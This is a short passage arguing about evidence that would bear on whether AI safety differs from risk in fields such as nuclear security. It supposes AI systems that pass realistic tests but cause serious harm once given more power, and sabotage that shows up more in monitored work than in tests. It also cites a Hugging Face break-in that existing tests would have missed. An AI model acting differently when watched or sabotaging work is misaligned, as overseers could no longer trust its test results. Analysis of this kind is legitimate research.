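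The view that the contrast between AI safety and other fields is overstated would be weaker if AI systems repeatedly passed realistic tests and then caused serious harm when they had more power. A growing gap between sabotage rates in tests and in monitored work would also count against it. Existing tests would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which is some evidence against this view, but one incident can't show a trend.

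Better measures in other fields could also make AI look more unusual. If governments released their records of false alarms and nuclear crises, outside researchers could then build a model from half of the cases and test whether it predicted which of the others came closest to war. A model that passed would give nuclear risk a tested measure that AI lacks.
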